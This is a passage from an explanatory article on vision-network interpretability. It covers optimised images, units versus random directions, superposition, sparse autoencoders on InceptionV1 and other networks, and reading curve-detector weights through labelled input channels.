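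They concluded that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images, but the measurement supports a somewhat weaker claim. Two photographs of aeroplanes share sky, lighting and composition as well as wings, and all of these make their activations more alike. An optimised image is supposed to leave out the sky, lighting and composition, so it would score below 1 even if it showed the wings perfectly. A score near 0 is harder to excuse in the middle layers, where one would expect some channels to respond to parts of objects. Comparing only the channels that contribute most to the network's score for the category would show how much of the gap matters.

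The paper also includes a proof about predicting a unit's response to an image. Suppose someone knows which image excites the unit most, which excites it least, and the unit's response to each. If they guess the midpoint of those two responses for any other image, they will be wrong by at most half the range. The proof shows that no method using the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for a linear unit with more than one pixel.

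The result for linear units is compatible with the fact that a linear unit's optimal stimulus is its filter, because that fact holds only when the norm of the image is fixed. In the proof, each pixel may instead take any value from 0 to 1, so the best image sets a pixel to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative. This image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. For example, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both respond most to (1, 1), with a response of 1, and least to (0, 0), with a response of 0, but they respond to (1, 0) with 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. For non-linear units, a different constraint on the image would not remove the problem, since a function can vary in almost any way between its highest and lowest points.

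The proof rules out a guarantee that optimised images are reliable, but it does not show that they usually mislead about trained networks, and the 82% in the first experiment shows that they can inform. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using the images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside photographs. On this view, an optimised image supplies a hypothesis, such as "this channel responds to fur", which researchers must check by other means. Olah and colleagues' spoon with a fur-like texture was such a check, as were Yosinski and colleagues' webcam experiments. Photographs can also mislead, because others have shown how to alter a network so that the photographs that most excite its units give a false impression of what those units do.

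### Random directions that also look meaningful

These experiments are all based on the assumption that a channel represents something in particular. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues questioned this by comparing units with random directions. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, the usual way to interpret unit i is to find the images for which the i-th number in the list is largest. They instead drew a random direction v and found the images for which φ(x)·v is largest.

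In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a layer's activation space. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the images with the highest activations along a random direction had as much in common as those with the highest activations for a single unit. One random direction, for instance, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They found the same in AlexNet with photographs. They concluded that the information lies in the layer's whole activation space, and that individual units have no special status in it.

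The comparison relied on looking at rows of images, and such rows might look coherent simply because a trained layer gives similar activations to similar images. The top images for almost any direction will therefore resemble each other. Suppose a layer has two channels, one that gives 3 for dogs and one that gives 3 for cars, and both give 0 otherwise. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), dogs score 2.4 and cars 1.8. The top images are all dogs, so the direction looks like a dog detector, although it responds to cars three quarters as strongly.

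In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a count. Using images in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and other concepts, they counted how many different concepts matched the responses of at least one unit. Then they applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's output stays the same. If units had no special status, the count should have stayed the same too. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that a complete rotation significantly reduced the count, both in a network trained on scenes and in one trained on ImageNet.

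Channels are therefore better than random directions, at least for concepts in the collection. A plausible reason is that rectification acts on each channel separately, so rotating the activations beforehand would change the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a layer's channels a privileged basis, meaning that training has some incentive to line features up with them. But the rotation test compares channels only with random directions, and other directions may be better than both.

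### More features than channels

Many channels respond to things with no obvious connection, like the channel in Yosinski and colleagues' network that responded to both dogs' faces and flowers. Researchers call these channels polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

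Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that compressed five features into two numbers and then recovered them with a rectified layer. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spaced their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

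As an illustration, the table below names the features after things a vision network might detect, and its first two columns of numbers give each feature's direction. To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products, subtracts 0.31 and rectifies the result.

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Result when only fur is present | Result when wheels and flowers are present |
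|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Flowers | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |

With only fur in the image, the activations are (0.31, 0.95). Wheels and flowers each get a faint signal of 0.31 because their directions overlap with fur's, and the subtraction removes it. With wheels and flowers together, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly in fur's direction. The layer's output then indicates fur, which is absent, and neither of the two features that are present.

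Such errors matter more when features often occur together. If each of the five features is present in 10% of images, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only 8% of images. If each is present in half the images, that figure rises to 81%. When features are rare, detecting five instead of two may be worth a few errors. Layers with hundreds of channels can represent many more features this way, because a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

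Superposition would make pictures of channels misleading in a predictable way. Channel 2 responds to fur at 0.95 and to flowers at 0.59, so the photographs that activate it most would nearly all show fur, while an optimised image might blend fur with petals. Both pictures would be accurate, but the channel is a poor choice of what to picture because it corresponds to neither fur nor flowers alone. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far results from such tiny networks carry over to real ones.

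### Splitting a layer into directions

If a layer's features are directions, one has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on another network's activations. It describes the activations x at one position of the image as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x, which is never negative. There are more directions than channels. Training minimises the squared error of this description plus a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, so that only a few directions are active at once. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding applied to activations instead of pixels, except that the autoencoder calculates the strengths in one step and does not have to search for them.

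The penalty makes the autoencoder use features rather than channels. In the example above, it could describe fur with 0.31 of channel 1 and 0.95 of channel 2, at a penalty of 1.26λ, but it would use the fur direction alone, because the penalty is then only λ. However, an autoencoder cannot separate combinations of features that produce activations in the same direction, so it would also describe wheels and flowers together as a weaker case of fur, at a penalty of 0.62λ.

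In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. To interpret each direction, Gorton optimised an image for it and collected photographs from ten levels of its activation, from weak to strong. Sampling across levels avoids relying only on the photographs with the most extreme activations, which had misled people in the prediction experiments.

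Several of the autoencoder's directions were easier to interpret than any channel. The autoencoder split one second-layer channel, which researchers had been unable to classify, into detectors of brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. It split another channel, which detects boundaries and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

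The most systematic evidence concerns curves. InceptionV1 has a well-known family of channels that each respond to curves facing a particular way, but some orientations have no channel. Gorton measured responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the autoencoder's directions matched the known channels, and others responded to the missing orientations, so the network was detecting those curves even though no single channel showed it.

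The result was less clear for a "double curve" channel, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one direction for each curve and a third that still responded to both. With a larger λ, the double direction weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This suggests that the double direction was a failure of the method rather than a feature of the network, but it also means that the features found depend on the researcher's choice of λ. Gorton described the work as a very early report that offers examples and does not measure how common such cases are.

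In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared channels with directions, using a version of Borowski and colleagues' task. The 481 participants judged 80 channels and 80 directions in each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The researchers found the directions using matrix factorisation rather than an autoencoder. The factorisation describes activations as sums of non-negative patterns. Participants recognised the common pattern more reliably for directions than for channels, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16, but this showed only when their directions were compared, because ResNet-50's channels mix features more.

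The choice of directions may have exaggerated the advantage. For each channel, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, split the layer's activations on these into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. The most common of ten patterns is likely to be coherent, whereas the channel was represented by everything that activated it.

### What the directions look like

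Recent work has optimised images for such directions with the methods used for channels. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten categories. For the direction most active on golf balls, the optimised image began as noise, then showed round shapes, and finally showed objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface.

Flovik then tested what the directions do by changing the weights of the network's final layer according to how much each channel contributes to a direction. Weakening the direction for churches reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other categories. Another direction responded to both church towers and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly on churches, which the network could probably recognise by other features such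 as stained glass. The top photographs alone could not have shown that difference. However, these directions come from the last layer before the output, where most of the strong ones correspond to one category each, so the result is weak evidence about directions in the middle of a network.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons, some healthy and some with mutations that cause Parkinson's disease. Single channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different structures in the cell. Directions from a sparse autoencoder separated such structures, and images optimised for some of these directions showed mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus, as a biologist might expect.

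The autoencoder that produced these clear pictures used a strong penalty, with about three directions active at a time, and left 72% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A version with a weaker penalty left only 24% unexplained, but with about 13 directions active. Classifiers trained on the directions were nearly as accurate as those trained on the original channels (88.2% against 90.3% for the clearest version), so the directions kept most of the information needed to tell the mutations apart, even though they give an incomplete account of the layer.

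In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested whether people understand such directions, though only in vision transformers. For each direction, people saw an image optimised with MACO, nine photographs, and maps of where the direction was active in them. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Chance was 50, and median scores ran from 71 for DINOv2, which learned without labels, to 86 for a transformer trained with labels. People also described each direction and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's directions, which they located least accurately. Since everyone saw the optimised image together with the photographs and maps, the scores do not show how much the image contributed.

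Directions may not be the right thing to picture either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that strengthening a feature in one layer can change its direction in the next. Suppose a feature has strength s, and two units in the next layer compute max(0, s) and max(0, s − 2). Their activations are (1, 0) at s = 1 and (4, 2) at s = 4. These point in different directions even though only the feature's strength has changed, so an autoencoder applied to that layer might count it as two features.

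### Reading deep weights with labelled inputs

Optimised images and photographs show only some of a unit's responses, whereas its weights determine all of them. For example, examining the weights of Geirhos and colleagues' misleading unit would reveal its connection to the classifier. Reading a deep filter's weights requires labels for its input channels, and pictures of those channels can serve as the labels, as with Voss and colleagues' car detector.

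InceptionV1's curve detectors are the best-studied case. A simplified version of such a filter has three positions, and its input channels detect short strokes that rise, run level or fall from left to right.

| Input channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising stroke | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level stroke | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling stroke | −1 | 0 | 1 |

One needs the labels to read the filter as a detector of arches, which rise on the left, level off and fall on the right. The same nine numbers could otherwise describe almost anything. An arch gives a response of 3, and a straight level line gives 1. A cup shape, which falls and then rises, gives −1, which rectification changes to 0.

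Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in the real network in 2020. The curve detectors take much of their input from simpler curve detectors one layer down. At each point along the curve, a simpler detector with a similar orientation excites the unit, and one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. The detectors for other orientations have nearly the same weights, rotated to match. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues tested this reading by writing the weights of a small network by hand, and obtained working curve detectors. They followed the principles they had found, which they could not have learned from a picture of a curve.

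Even here, reading the weights takes some multiplication. Most of the curve detectors have 5×5 filters, but a set of 1×1 filters first mixes the 256 channels of the layer below into 32. To get weights on the original 256 channels, which have labels, one multiplies the two sets of filters together, turning a filter of 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 weights into one of 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400. This ignores the rectification between the two sets, and ignoring it can hide a real connection, as it did for the boundary detectors.

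The labels are a more serious limit. If a lower channel responds to both fur and flowers, a large weight on it does not show which of them matters to the unit above. Directions could help, because the autoencoder's description of the lower layer carries over to any filter w that reads it:

w·x = w·b + Σ fᵢ(x)(w·dᵢ) + w·e,

where e is the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out. The number w·dᵢ is the filter's weight on direction i, so one can label the directions with pictures and read the filter through them. The last term shows the cost of a description that is sparse but incomplete. If w happens to depend on what the autoencoder missed, the reading will be wrong however clear the pictures are.

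Such a reading must also cover every channel that helps to represent a feature. InceptionV1 computes each later layer in parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton at first trained autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. Autoencoders trained on the whole layer showed that many features are spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) went on to report examples of features spread over more than one layer, and left explaining the whole network to future work, perhaps with automated labelling.
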